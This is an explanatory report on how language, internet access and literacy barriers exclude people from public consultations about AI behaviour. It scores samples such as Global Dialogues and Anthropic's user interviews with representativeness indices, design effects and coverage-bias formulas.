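# Language, internet access and literacy barriers in global consultations on AI

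## What AI consultations are and who cannot take part in them

In an AI consultation, a company, institute or public body asks members of the public for their values or preferences about artificial intelligence, through surveys, interviews or group deliberation. The first large consultations date from 2023, when companies that build language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) began asking outsiders how a chatbot should behave on contested subjects. Most consultations since then have been held online, in writing and in a limited set of languages. People who are offline, read little or speak other languages have had no say in them, although some organisers present the results as the views of the world.

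Consultation results have several uses, including training AI models. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training could not achieve, they had 275 statements left. They used the ones with the broadest support to write a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language, and trained a model to follow it. That model showed less social bias than a similar model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests.

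A consultation can also lead a company to edit its existing rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people read a series of sensitive prompts, ranked four possible chatbot answers to each, and explained their choices. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings matched the spec about 80% of the time. Where they differed, OpenAI drew up possible changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

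Meta says that one of its Community Forums, an online discussion of harassment in virtual reality, contributed directly to a new muting feature. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* as evidence for its flagship publication, the Human Development Report. The Collective Intelligence Project wants its *Global Dialogues*, a recurring survey that includes some discussion, to steer both model development and AI policy, and it takes questions from laboratories and governments. Anthropic interviewed its own users for *What 81,000 people want from AI* and says that the answers inform how it builds Claude. By the time it published *Inviting hard questions* (2026), it had also surveyed 52,000 Americans, and it promised to report publicly on what it does about people's concerns.

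### The main consultations and their languages

Organisers publish countries and sample sizes more readily than languages. Global Dialogues runs in seven languages, according to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study by its recruiter, the survey company Prolific. Banks does not name the languages. Meta's overview of its forums lists no languages. Huang and colleagues mention no language requirement when describing recruitment, though the statements they quote are all in English.

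Participant counts vary by source. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 people over seven rounds, while the round-by-round figures in *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) add up to 7,522.

| Consultation | Year | People | Countries | Languages | Mode and recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues | Published 2024 | 1,002 | United States | No requirement in the account of recruitment; quoted statements in English | Web; a survey company found adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region |
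| Model Spec input, OpenAI | 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 | Had to read English; could write reasons in own language | Written ranking task; about a third of participants lived in the US |
| Global Dialogues, Hadfield and Konya | Seven rounds to 2025 | 971 to 1,280 a round | About 55 to 65 a round | Seven, according to Banks | Web; online panel with regional quotas |
| 81,000 interviews, Anthropic | December 2025 | 80,508 | 159 | 70 | Online interview by an AI system; invitation to every Claude.ai account holder |
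| Global survey, UNDP | November 2024 to January 2025 | 21,214 | 21 | 36 | Phone in 19 countries, web in Germany and the US |
| Community Forums on AI, Meta | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 1,545; 887; 503 | 4; 5; 2 | None on the overview page | Online group discussion; polling firms recruit in each country |

Anthropic's interviews covered 70 languages and Global Dialogues covered seven, but these counts measure somewhat different things. Anthropic's AI interviewer converses in the participant's own language, so 70 is the number of languages spoken in interviews with people who already used the product. The Global Dialogues organisers translated their questions into seven languages beforehand. A consultation can therefore cover many languages and still tightly restrict who can take part, as Anthropic's did by requiring an account with one chatbot.

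### How people get into a sample

The target population of a consultation is the group whose views its organisers claim to report. For Huang and colleagues that was American adults, and for Global Dialogues it is more or less all of humanity. Organisers cannot ask everyone, so they draw participants from a list or through a procedure, called the sampling frame. People outside the frame cannot be sampled, however large the sample is. The frame for Anthropic's interviews was the list of Claude.ai accounts. Nobody has a frame for the whole world, as Hadfield and Konya point out, so every global consultation uses a partial substitute.

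The best substitute is a probability sample, in which every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Statisticians can use these chances to calculate how far luck alone may have pushed the result from the true figure for the frame. One way to draw such a sample is random digit dialling, in which a computer generates phone numbers at random and interviewers call them. UNDP used this method in some of its countries.

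Participants can be found faster and more cheaply through an online panel, which is a pool of people who have signed up to take paid surveys over the internet. Global Dialogues recruits from one called Prolific, which sets quotas by region, so if Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it gets 8.5% of the sample. In regions where Prolific has few members, it fills the places first come, first served, from any country in the region. The quota controls how many Southeast Asians take part but not which ones, and all of them will be people who found a paid survey site and joined it.

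Organisers sometimes deliberately exclude some people. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with "generative AI" because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. They judged the risk of bias acceptable because 58% of Americans had already heard of or used ChatGPT, which leaves about four in ten who had not. Meta's forums do not formally require familiarity with AI, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), which runs them with Meta, found that about 60% of participants in the 2023 forum had used ChatGPT beforehand.

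A consultation can ask people questions over the web, by phone, by recorded voice or face to face. These channels are called modes, and each has different requirements for taking part. To answer a web questionnaire, people need an internet connection, a device and, nearly always, the ability to read. To take part in a phone interview, they need a phone and must share a language with the interviewer.

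After the fieldwork, analysts can correct some of the imbalance by weighting, which means counting some respondents' answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If rural women are 10% of a population and 5% of a sample, each of their answers counts double. If the sample has no rural women, there are no answers to weight, and Hadfield and Konya describe such gaps as uncorrectable. A less visible problem arises when a web survey includes a few rural women. All of them are online, but weighting uses their answers to represent rural women who are offline too. If the two groups would have answered differently, the result has coverage bias, the error that comes from differences between the people inside the frame and the people outside it.

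### Language, connection and reading

Three barriers keep people out of a consultation even when the organisers would welcome them: the questionnaire is not available in a language they know well, they lack an internet connection or a device, or they cannot read the questions.

**Language.** OpenAI's requirement that participants read English is the clearest example of a language barrier, and the company lists it among the sources of selection bias in its results. Ethnologue, a widely used catalogue of the world's languages, estimates that about 1.5 billion people speak English, most of them as a second language. That is fewer than one in five of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Even this figure overstates how many could take part, since a person can get by in spoken English and still struggle to read four chatbot answers closely enough to rank them. OpenAI let participants explain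 their rankings in their native language, which presumably improved the explanations but did not open the consultation to people who cannot read English.

Translation opens consultations to more people, but only those who speak a supported language. In Global Dialogues, people from seven language groups can read and answer one another through automatic translation. A panel member who speaks none of the seven languages well has to use a second or third language or drop out, and the published results do not show these dropouts.

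**Connection.** The UN's agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. Country income makes by far the largest difference:

| Group | Share using the internet, 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
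| Everyone else | 74% |

Lack of network coverage explains little of this. About 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network and 24% are offline, so at least 21% have coverage but do not use the internet. Price is one likely reason. The median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income per head in the least developed countries, compared with 1.2% worldwide. People who are online in poor countries also ration their data, using an average of 3.4 gigabytes a month per mobile broadband subscription, compared with 20 in rich countries. Joining a consultation with several hours of video discussion would therefore add proportionally more to their usual data use.

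In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, which is more than use the internet. A phone survey there can therefore reach more people than a web survey, but it still misses a large minority.

Meta says it gives forum participants access to technology, an internet connection and childcare as needed. This helps people whom a polling firm has already found, but finding them seems to be harder. Most of the ten teams that OpenAI paid to try out democratic methods for governing AI had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

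A written questionnaire is useless to people who cannot read it, even if it is in their mother tongue and they have a phone to open it on. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a UN DESA notice for UNESCO's International Literacy Day, gives the number of adults and young people who lacked basic literacy in 2024 as 739 million. UNDP's *The words that change lives* repeated the figure in September 2026. Two-thirds of these people are women. The literacy rate is 88% among adults and 93% among young people.

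The true number of people who could not manage a written AI consultation must be higher, because national statistics generally count a person as literate if they can read and write a short, simple statement about everyday life. Huang and colleagues set a harder task, in which participants had to vote on at least 30 written statements about a chatbot's behaviour before they could add one of their own. Having an interviewer read the questions aloud removes this barrier, but among the consultations in the overview table, only UNDP's phone interviews routinely did this.

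### Why removing one barrier may bring in few people

The groups with less internet access also tend to have lower literacy. Six in ten of the world's illiterate adults live in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia, according to UN DESA. Women are less likely than men to be online and make up most of those who cannot read. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Literacy Day, 8 September 2026* (2026) lists poverty, disability, conflict and displacement among the factors that shape access to literacy, and each of these probably affects internet access too. Age probably affects both as well, although ITU's figure for people outside the 15 to 24 bracket combines older people with small children, so it is a poor guide to older people's access. There is no comparable worldwide count for language. People who left school early have usually had less chance to learn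 English or a national language there, which suggests that the language barrier affects the same groups.

Anyone deciding which barriers to spend money on needs to know whether they affect the same people. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 50 are offline, 50 cannot read the questionnaire and 50 do not know its language. If these barriers are independent, only 12 or 13 people can take part, and a good translation doubles that to 25. If the same 50 people face all three barriers, the other 50 can already take part. Translating the questionnaire, handing out phones or reading the questions aloud would then add nobody on its own, but doing all three would let the remaining 50 take part.

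Real populations lie somewhere between these two cases. The ITU and UN figures are for groups, so we cannot tell from them how many individuals face two or three barriers at once, but they suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. By the same figures, a web survey translated into every language would still reach at most 32% of people in low-income countries.

One of the teams OpenAI funded, from the Philippine news organisation Rappler, held focus groups in person as well as online, so participants did not necessarily need an internet connection. But the team's speech recognition software struggled to transcribe what they said in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

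## Defining the population and measuring who is missing

Organisers have to decide whose views they mean to report before they can count who is missing. A sample of 1,000 people with Claude accounts may be excellent if the target population is Claude users, but if the target is humanity, it excludes the people without accounts, who make up nearly all of that population.

### Choosing the target population

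The most ambitious choice is to count everyone in the world equally. Evan Hadfield, in *The Global Representativeness Index*, treats this as the default for research that claims a global perspective, and calls it "one person, one unit of representativeness". The argument for it is that AI affects even people who have never used a chatbot, for instance when an employer uses it to sort job applications, and they have as much right to a say as anyone else. An organiser who does this well can claim to know what share of the world's people hold a view. That claim is the hardest to support, because it covers everyone who is offline. Counting everyone equally also gives India and China together more than a third of the weight, so a world average can be a poor guide to opinion in Ghana or Peru.

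A company may prefer to hear from people who already use AI, because they know what the product does well and badly and can be reached through their accounts. Anthropic said it interviewed its own users because it wanted hopes and fears that came from experience instead of abstract projections. This approach lets a company report what its users want, but it leaves out people who tried the product and gave up, or who never started because it works badly in their language. A company that listens only to its users could go on improving the product for the same people. Anthropic's usage data show that its users are unevenly spread, with the US, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea leading in overall use of Claude.ai. Anthropic has also surveyed Americans in general and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. It could not have made that claim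 about Americans from interviews with its own users.

The remaining option is to go to the people with the most at stake, such as translators who are losing work or the workers who label training data. A sample that mirrors the world will contain hardly any of them. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a proportional sample of 1,000 has one member. Recruiting more of them lets an organiser make claims about that group, though not about the public. But somebody has to decide who is affected and how much, often before the effects have happened. Hadfield's index accepts custom targets, and his examples show why this decision matters. A survey on adapting to climate change might weight countries by their vulnerability, while one on AI governance might weight them by AI capability or regulatory influence. The second scheme would give extra say to the countries that already have the most power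 over the technology.

All three choices are defensible if the headline matches the choice. Organisers should choose before fieldwork, or they will be tempted to pick whichever population makes the sample look most representative. The Collective Intelligence Project gives Afrobarometer, a survey network covering 39 African countries, an overall score of 0.81 out of 1 when it compares the sample with the population of those countries. Compared with the whole world, the same sample would score about 0.35. The higher score is the fair one because Afrobarometer claims to speak only for the 39 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project can't choose a narrower population for its own survey, Global Dialogues, because it describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

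### Scoring the mismatch

These scores come from the Global Representativeness Index (GRI), which compares the make-up of a sample with that of the target population. Analysts first divide people into groups, also called strata, such as Indian women aged 26 to 35. For each group i, they take its share of the sample, pᵢ, and its share of the population, qᵢ. Then:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose half of a population is rural, and a sample of 1,000 has 200 rural and 800 urban participants. The rural share is 30 percentage points too low and the urban share is 30 points too high. These gaps add up to 60 points, but the sum counts each misplaced participant twice, because every extra urban participant is also a missing rural one. Half the sum, 0.30, is the share of the sample that would have to change groups to match the population. The index is 1 minus this share, or 0.70. A score of 1 means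 that all the shares match, and 0 means that the sample and the population have no group in common.

Weighting can correct this imbalance. Each rural answer counts 2.5 times (0.5 divided by 0.2) and each urban answer 0.625 times. The estimate is then right on average if the rural participants answer as other rural people would. It is less precise, however, because half of the result now depends on 200 people.

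To work out the loss, start from the weighted estimate, which is each group's average answer multiplied by its population share and added up. If individual answers have the same variance σ² in every group, the average for a group of N × pᵢ participants has variance σ² / (N × pᵢ). Multiplying that average by qᵢ multiplies its variance by qᵢ². Adding up the groups gives:

Variance of the weighted estimate = (σ² / N) × Σ qᵢ² / pᵢ

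A simple random sample of N people would have a variance of σ² / N. The design effect is the first variance divided by the second, and the effective sample size follows from it:

Design effect = Σ qᵢ² / pᵢ

Effective sample size = N / design effect

In the example, the design effect is 0.25 / 0.2 + 0.25 / 0.8, or about 1.56, so the 1,000 participants give the same precision as a simple random sample of 640. This accounts only for random sampling error. The derivation treats the 200 rural participants as a random sample of rural people, which volunteers from an online panel are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

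### Why too few people cost more than too many

A shortage and a surplus of the same size lower the index equally but change the design effect by different amounts. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* gives the example of a group with 10% of the population and 1% of the sample. If everyone else forms a second group, the GRI is 0.91, the design effect is 1.82, and 1,000 participants give an effective sample size of 550. If a group with 1% of the population instead makes up 10% of the sample, the GRI is still 0.91, but the design effect is only 1.09 and the effective sample size is 917.

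In the first case, ten participants represent a tenth of the population, so one odd answer moves the total by a percentage point. In the second, the organisers have done 90 more interviews than they needed with a small group, but they still have 900 for everyone else.

Halving the number of participants from a group doubles its term in the sum. (Hadfield writes that doubling a group's weight quadruples its contribution, but this is true only when the weight doubles because the group's population share has doubled.) The term grows without limit as the number of participants approaches zero. At zero, there are no answers to weight, and the formula would require dividing by zero. In practice, analysts drop the empty group and scale up the population shares of the others so that they add up to 1. The calculation then works, but the result describes a smaller population than the one in the headline.

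### The audit of Global Dialogues

In February 2026, Hadfield published index scores for seven rounds of Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people. Sorting participants by country, gender and age gives 2,699 possible groups. With this grouping, the rounds scored between 0.33 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.34, which is "poor" on the index's scale.

No sample of this size could score 1, because most of the 2,699 groups hold less than a thousandth of the world's people and a sample cannot include a fraction of a person. Hadfield estimated the maximum score by simulating the best possible allocation 1,000 times. The maximum was 0.43 for 100 participants, 0.79 for 1,000 and 0.87 for 2,000. Global Dialogues reached about 43% of the maximum for its sample size. Its scores hardly changed from round to round, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

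| Division of participants | Mean GRI, seven rounds | Ceiling for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | Not given |
| Continent | 0.83 | Not given |
| World region | 0.76 | Not given |
| Urban or rural | 0.63 | Not given |
| Country | 0.60 | Not given |
| Country by religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country by urban or rural | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country by gender by age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The score for world regions is lower than expected for a survey with regional quotas. About a quarter of the places went to people from the wrong region. This may be because, as Banks mentions, when a quota fills slowly, the recruiter first tries to attract more people and then redistributes the remaining places.

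Because the urban and rural score compares only two groups, a GRI of 0.63 means that the rural share of the sample was 37 percentage points too low. The index takes its population figures from the UN's 2018 urbanisation estimates, which put roughly 45% of the world's people in rural areas, so only about 8% of the participants can have been rural. Weighting the sample to match the world population would mean counting each rural participant nearly six times.

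Precision falls further when the analyst also weights each country's urban and rural people to their correct proportions. The mean design effect is then 11.4, and a round of Global Dialogues has an average effective sample size of 96. This gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for a simple random sample of 1,075. The Collective Intelligence Project reports as a headline finding that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. If an analyst reweighted a single round in this way, a result of 58% would be compatible with a true figure between 48% and 68%.

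On country by gender by age, the design effect is much smaller, at 3.04, and the mean effective sample size is 189. Readers who check this will find that it doesn't add up: 1,075 divided by 3.04 is 354. The difference comes from a coverage factor, f, in the formula that Hadfield uses for all his results:

Effective sample size = N × f / design effect

Here f is the share of participants who belong to a group that also appears in the population data. It must be about 0.53 to reduce 354 to 189, and the figures for individual rounds imply values between 0.47 and 0.57. When groups are defined by country and urban or rural residence, f is close to 1. Hadfield says that reweighting uses up roughly two-thirds of the data budget, but that figure accounts only for the design effect. With the coverage factor included, the loss is more than four-fifths.

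Nearly half of the participants match no group, which is odd because everyone lives in some country and has some age, and the population data cover almost every country. Afrobarometer's figures imply a factor of only 0.61, although its sample fills nearly every group of meaningful size. Hadfield gives no explanation. Missing answers or age brackets that don't match the UN's seem more likely causes than recruitment. If so, the GRI of 0.34 is also too low, because the published procedure counts unmatched participants as misallocated. Under that procedure, a survey with f at 0.53 could never score above 0.53. The urban and rural figures do not have this problem, so they are more reliable evidence.

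The audit is not independent. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs Global Dialogues, and Andrew Konya, who co-wrote the index's software, works for Remesh, whose platform hosts the conversations. But Hadfield published poor scores for his own organisation's survey, along with the code and data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The Collective Intelligence Project's later version of the results adds an eighth round of 904 people, which scored 0.30 on country by gender by age, the lowest score so far.

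### How larger surveys compare

The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about their values since 1981, and it uses probability samples. Latinobarómetro surveys public opinion in 17 Latin American countries. Hadfield scored these two surveys and Afrobarometer by the same method.

| Survey | People | Target population | GRI, country by gender by age | Effective sample size | GRI, urban or rural |
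|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, mean of seven rounds | 1,075 | World | 0.34 | 189 | 0.63 |
| World Values Survey, mean of seven waves | 57,600 | World | 0.20 | 5,695 | 0.85 |
| Afrobarometer, Round 9 | 53,444 | 39 African countries | 0.53 | 16,152 | 0.94 |
| Latinobarómetro, 2023 | About 19,200 | 17 Latin American countries | 0.48 | 5,666 | 0.92 (mean of 2023 and 2024) |

Global Dialogues scores higher than the World Values Survey on the first score with a fiftieth of the participants. The World Values Survey draws probability samples, so the Collective Intelligence Project is unfair to present this as deliberate design beating convenience sampling. The survey scores lower because it covers fewer countries, about 40 a wave compared with 59, and interviews roughly the same number of people in each country whatever its population. Within the countries it covers, the World Values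 Survey reaches rural people far better. Its effective sample size is also 30 times as large.

Recruiting equal numbers of participants per country works well for comparing countries, since estimates for small and large countries are then equally precise, but it gives a poor world average. For designers who want both comparisons and a world average, Hadfield suggests a compromise, the Strategic Representativeness Index. It works like the GRI but sets each group's target in proportion to the square root of its population, so a country with 100 times as many people gets ten times as many participants.

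Afrobarometer leads in every column except the number of participants, partly because it does not try to represent the whole world, which would require many more countries. People designing an AI consultation could still learn from its urban and rural score of 0.94, since online recruitment has scored far lower.

### Language, internet use and literacy

The index includes population data for 13 divisions, all built from country, region, continent, age, gender, religion and urban or rural residence. None involves language, internet use or literacy, so a consultation could get a perfect score on all 13 without hearing from anyone who is offline or unable to read. The urban and rural score partly reflects this gap, because rural people are less likely to be online, but an online panel could improve that score by recruiting more rural internet users.

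Analysts can add any division for which they have population figures. Internet use needs only two groups, people who are online and people who are not. ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of the world's people are online and 24% are not, whereas all participants in a web consultation are online. The gap is 24 percentage points for each group. Half the sum of the two gaps is 0.24, and subtracting this from 1 gives a score of 0.76. Across low-income countries, where 32% of people are online, the same calculation gives 0.32. These are the highest scores a web consultation can reach on this division, even with a bigger sample or better quotas among internet users.

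The same reasoning applies to any requirement for taking part. If a share m of the population cannot meet it, the score on that division is at most 1 − m.

| Condition for taking part | Target population | Highest possible GRI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the internet | World | 0.76 |
| Uses the internet | Low-income countries | 0.32 |
| Owns a mobile phone | World, aged ten and over | 0.84 |
| Owns a mobile phone | Low-income countries, aged ten and over | 0.57 |
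| Has basic literacy | Adults worldwide | 0.88 |
| Speaks English | World | 0.18 |

When people must meet several conditions to take part in a consultation, the ceiling is the share who meet all of them, which is never higher than the lowest share for any one condition. For a web questionnaire in low-income countries, the ceiling is probably below 0.32, the share of people who use the internet, because some internet users there read poorly or don't know the questionnaire's language.

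The figures are estimates, and for poor countries they are shaky. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use in low-income countries at 23%, and the following year's edition put it at 32%. Some of that rise may come from better data rather than new users, because ITU revises its older estimates whenever it publishes new ones. Organisers should name the edition they used.

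The effective sample size does not show that offline people are missing. In a web consultation with 1,000 participants, the offline group is empty, so the analyst drops it and scales the online group up to 100% of the population. The design effect is then 1. The coverage factor is also 1, because it measures the share of participants who match a group, not the share of the population that the sample reaches. The formula therefore gives an effective sample size of 1,000. Reporting only this number would hide the absence of offline people, which is a good reason to publish the ceiling next to it.

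### What reweighting does to Anthropic's interviews

A very large sample does little to represent people outside the sampling frame. Of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, about 23,000 came from North America and about 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than three times North America's population.

Anthropic rated each participant's attitude to AI on a scale from 1 to 7 and counted 5 or above as positive. It reports that 67% of participants were positive and 33% negative, so "negative" seems to include neutral participants. The negative share ranges from 24.2% in Sub-Saharan Africa to 35.6% in Western Europe. The regions with the most interviews are among the most negative, so the overall 33% is weighted towards their rates.

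The table compares Anthropic's rounded interview counts with rough regional populations from UN estimates. It uses the usual UN country groupings, except that Northern Europe is included in Western Europe and Iran in the Middle East. Anthropic's groupings may differ slightly.

| Region | Interviews | Population, millions | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 390 | 34.5% |
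| Western Europe | 15,000 | 310 | 35.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 1,650 | 34.5% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 440 | 34.0% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 670 | 26.3% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 1,990 | 30.8% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 700 | 28.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 1,270 | 24.2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 400 | 29.2% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 50 | 35.5% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 280 | 30.6% |
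| Central Asia | Under 500 | 80 | 31.1% |

Weighting each region's rate by its number of interviews gives 33.0%, which matches Anthropic's own average. Weighting by population instead gives 30.4%. This counts each interview from Sub-Saharan Africa about 37 times as much as one from North America, yet it changes the average by less than three percentage points. No choice of populations could change the average much, because it must lie between the lowest and highest regional rates, 24.2% and 35.6%.

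The reweighted sample looks respectable by the measures above. Its GRI by region is only about 0.51, but its design effect of roughly 2.7 leaves an effective sample size of about 30,000 and a margin of error of about half a percentage point. A reader could mistake 30.4%, plus or minus half a point, for the share of humanity with a negative view of AI.

Weighting changes how much each region counts but doesn't change who answered within it. All 2,000 participants from Sub-Saharan Africa had a Claude account and chose to give an interview. The figure of 30.4% would be the same even if people in the region without an account were twice as wary of AI. Anthropic says its participants were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. It also asked about their hopes before their concerns, which may have made them sound more positive.

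Reweighting may even make the result a worse estimate for the public. Anthropic suggests several reasons why users in poorer countries were more positive, including that Claude attracts early adopters who are keen on new technology. Where few people use AI, its users are probably less typical of the population than where AI use is common. Weighting by population gives such users more influence, which could partly explain the drop from 33.0% to 30.4%.

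East Asia has a similar problem on a larger scale. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so most of the 10,000 East Asian interviews presumably came from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The weighting still uses them to represent 1.4 billion people in China. If the true rate in China were ten points higher or lower, the world figure would shift by 1.7 points, more than half of the total change from reweighting.

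More detailed weighting would not make up for the absence of people who don't use Claude. Anthropic inferred participants' occupations from what they mentioned in the interview, so analysts could correct for occupation only roughly. Even with perfect records of every participant's job, age and education, they would still be adjusting one group of Claude users to resemble another. Researchers need to survey at least some non-users to find out how they differ.

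## Estimating whether the missing people would answer differently

Leaving offline people out of a web survey causes coverage bias only if they would have answered differently. The size of that bias depends on how many people are missing and how far their answers would differ from participants' answers.

### The coverage-bias formula

Let m be the share of the target population outside the sampling frame, Y_in the average answer of the people inside it and Y_out the average answer of the people outside. The true average is:

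True value = (1 − m) × Y_in + m × Y_out

A survey that reaches only the people inside estimates Y_in. Subtracting the true value from Y_in leaves the error:

Coverage bias = m × (Y_in − Y_out)

Suppose 60% of online people and 40% of offline people support a proposal, a difference of 20 points. Worldwide, 24% of people are offline, so a web survey overstates support by 0.24 × 20, or 4.8 points, and true support is 55.2%. In low-income countries, where 68% are offline, the error is 13.6 points and true support is 46.4%, so the web survey would wrongly show majority support.

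The formula does not include the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, the bias of 4.8 points is already larger than the random error of about 3 points either way.

Organisers who don't know how differently offline people would answer can calculate how large the difference would have to be to overturn a finding. In Global Dialogues, 58% of participants trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. With 24% of the world offline, the offline figure would have to be at least 33 points lower (8 divided by 0.24), at about 25%, for the world figure to fall below half. In a country with 68% offline, a difference of 12 points would be enough. Without any assumption about offline people, the world figure could be anywhere from 44% (if none of them agree) to 68% (if all of them do).

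Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI between April and June 2026, according to *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. A survey of AI users therefore excludes about 81% of that age group. If users' and non-users' answers differed by 20 points, the survey's estimate for the whole age group would be wrong by about 16 points.

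### Surveys that reached people offline

In January 2024, OpenAI reported that some of the ten teams it had funded found online recruits to be more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. This is early evidence of a difference that could affect any consultation on model behaviour, but OpenAI's summary does not give the size of the difference, so it can't go into the formula.

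For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), Gallup asked a much larger sample of 125,911 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Many of the participants were offline.

| Answer | With internet access | Without internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly help | 44% | 28% |
| Mostly harm | 26% | 32% |
| No opinion | 22% | 23% |
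| Don't know or refused | 5% | 15% |

Among all participants, 39% chose "mostly help". An online-only version of the poll would have reported 44%, a coverage bias of 5 points.

Some of the 16-point gap in optimism reflects where people live. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected AI to help, compared with 22% in Eastern Africa, where only 29% had used the internet in the past month. Differences between countries can create a gap even if internet access has no effect on anyone's opinion. If two countries of equal size had these levels of optimism, and 90% of people were online in the first and 30% in the second, 48% of all online people would be optimists, compared with 26% of all offline people. Weighting each country to its correct share of the population would remove this entire 22-point gap. For a consultation with accurate country shares, the relevant gap is therefore the one within countries,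 which is probably smaller than 16 points.

Education doesn't account for the gap in the same way. Among people with primary schooling or less, 34% expected AI to help, compared with 43% of those in the group who had internet access. If about 38% of the group were online, as their reported internet use suggests, then about 28% of the offline members expected AI to help. This difference is almost as large as in the whole sample, so an online survey could match the population's education levels and still overestimate how many people expect AI to help.

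Gallup also conducted the poll more than a year before ChatGPT came out, asking about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Its 2026 World Poll, which is to cover about 140 countries, should provide a better measure. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the first 37 countries. *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (ABC Color, 2026) lists Egypt, the Palestinian territories and the United States as exceptions, and adds that people who use AI more are substantially more positive.

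These results do not yet show what offline people think. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup skips the attitude questions for anyone who has not heard of AI. In Malawi, only 12% had heard of it and 3% had ever used it. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people per country, so at most about 120 Malawians answered the attitude questions, and the margin of error is at least 9 points. Prothom Alo reports that in Bangladesh, 64.2% had not heard of AI, 25.7% had heard of it but never used it, and 10.1% had used it. Gallup's sample there included people without internet access, but its findings on attitudes describe little more than a third of the population. Gallup plans to publish the full results in January 2027.

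Other recent surveys compare people with more and less exposure to technology, without isolating those who are offline. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, reported on a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. In many of them, people who were online less often were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was particularly wide in Greece, where 52% of people who were online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. But the first group included people who went online several times a day. Age probably explains much of the difference, since 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Weighting an online sample by age would correct for part of this difference.

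Afrobarometer's *Africans Are Increasingly Online* cannot show whether Africans missing from AI consultations would answer differently. Its researchers phoned people in seven countries in 2025, but they interviewed only internet users and asked about digital safety.

AI users and non-users can hold very different views even where most people are online. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that 71% of Americans who used generative AI every day called it just another advancement that humans would learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who are already relaxed about it may be more likely to use it. Either way, a company that interviews only its users will hear more favorable views than it would from the public. The 36-point gap is probably an upper estimate of the difference between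 users and non-users, because occasional users are likely to fall between daily users and people who never use AI.

### The same country online and by phone

Since 2021, the UK government has directly compared the answers of people in its online survey panel with those of people the panel misses. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which started the survey, added phone interviews to reach the second group. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the fourth wave as *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). For that wave, its contractor surveyed 4,947 people online and phoned 200 "digitally disengaged" people, who had very little to do with digital services.

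| Answer | Online sample | Phone sample |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on society | About 40% | 43% |
| AI will have a negative effect on society | About 30% | 34% |
| AI will have a positive effect on me | About 40% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on me | About 30% | 51% |
| Trusts the National Health Service (NHS) | 85% | 80% |
| Trusts academic researchers | 76% | 42% |
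| Trusts social media companies | 33% | 6% |

The two groups held similar views of what AI would do for society, but the phone participants were 23 points less likely to expect it to benefit them personally. Only 77 phone participants, all of whom had heard of AI, answered the AI questions. That gives a margin of error of about 11 points for an answer near 50%, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference in views about society. The 23-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

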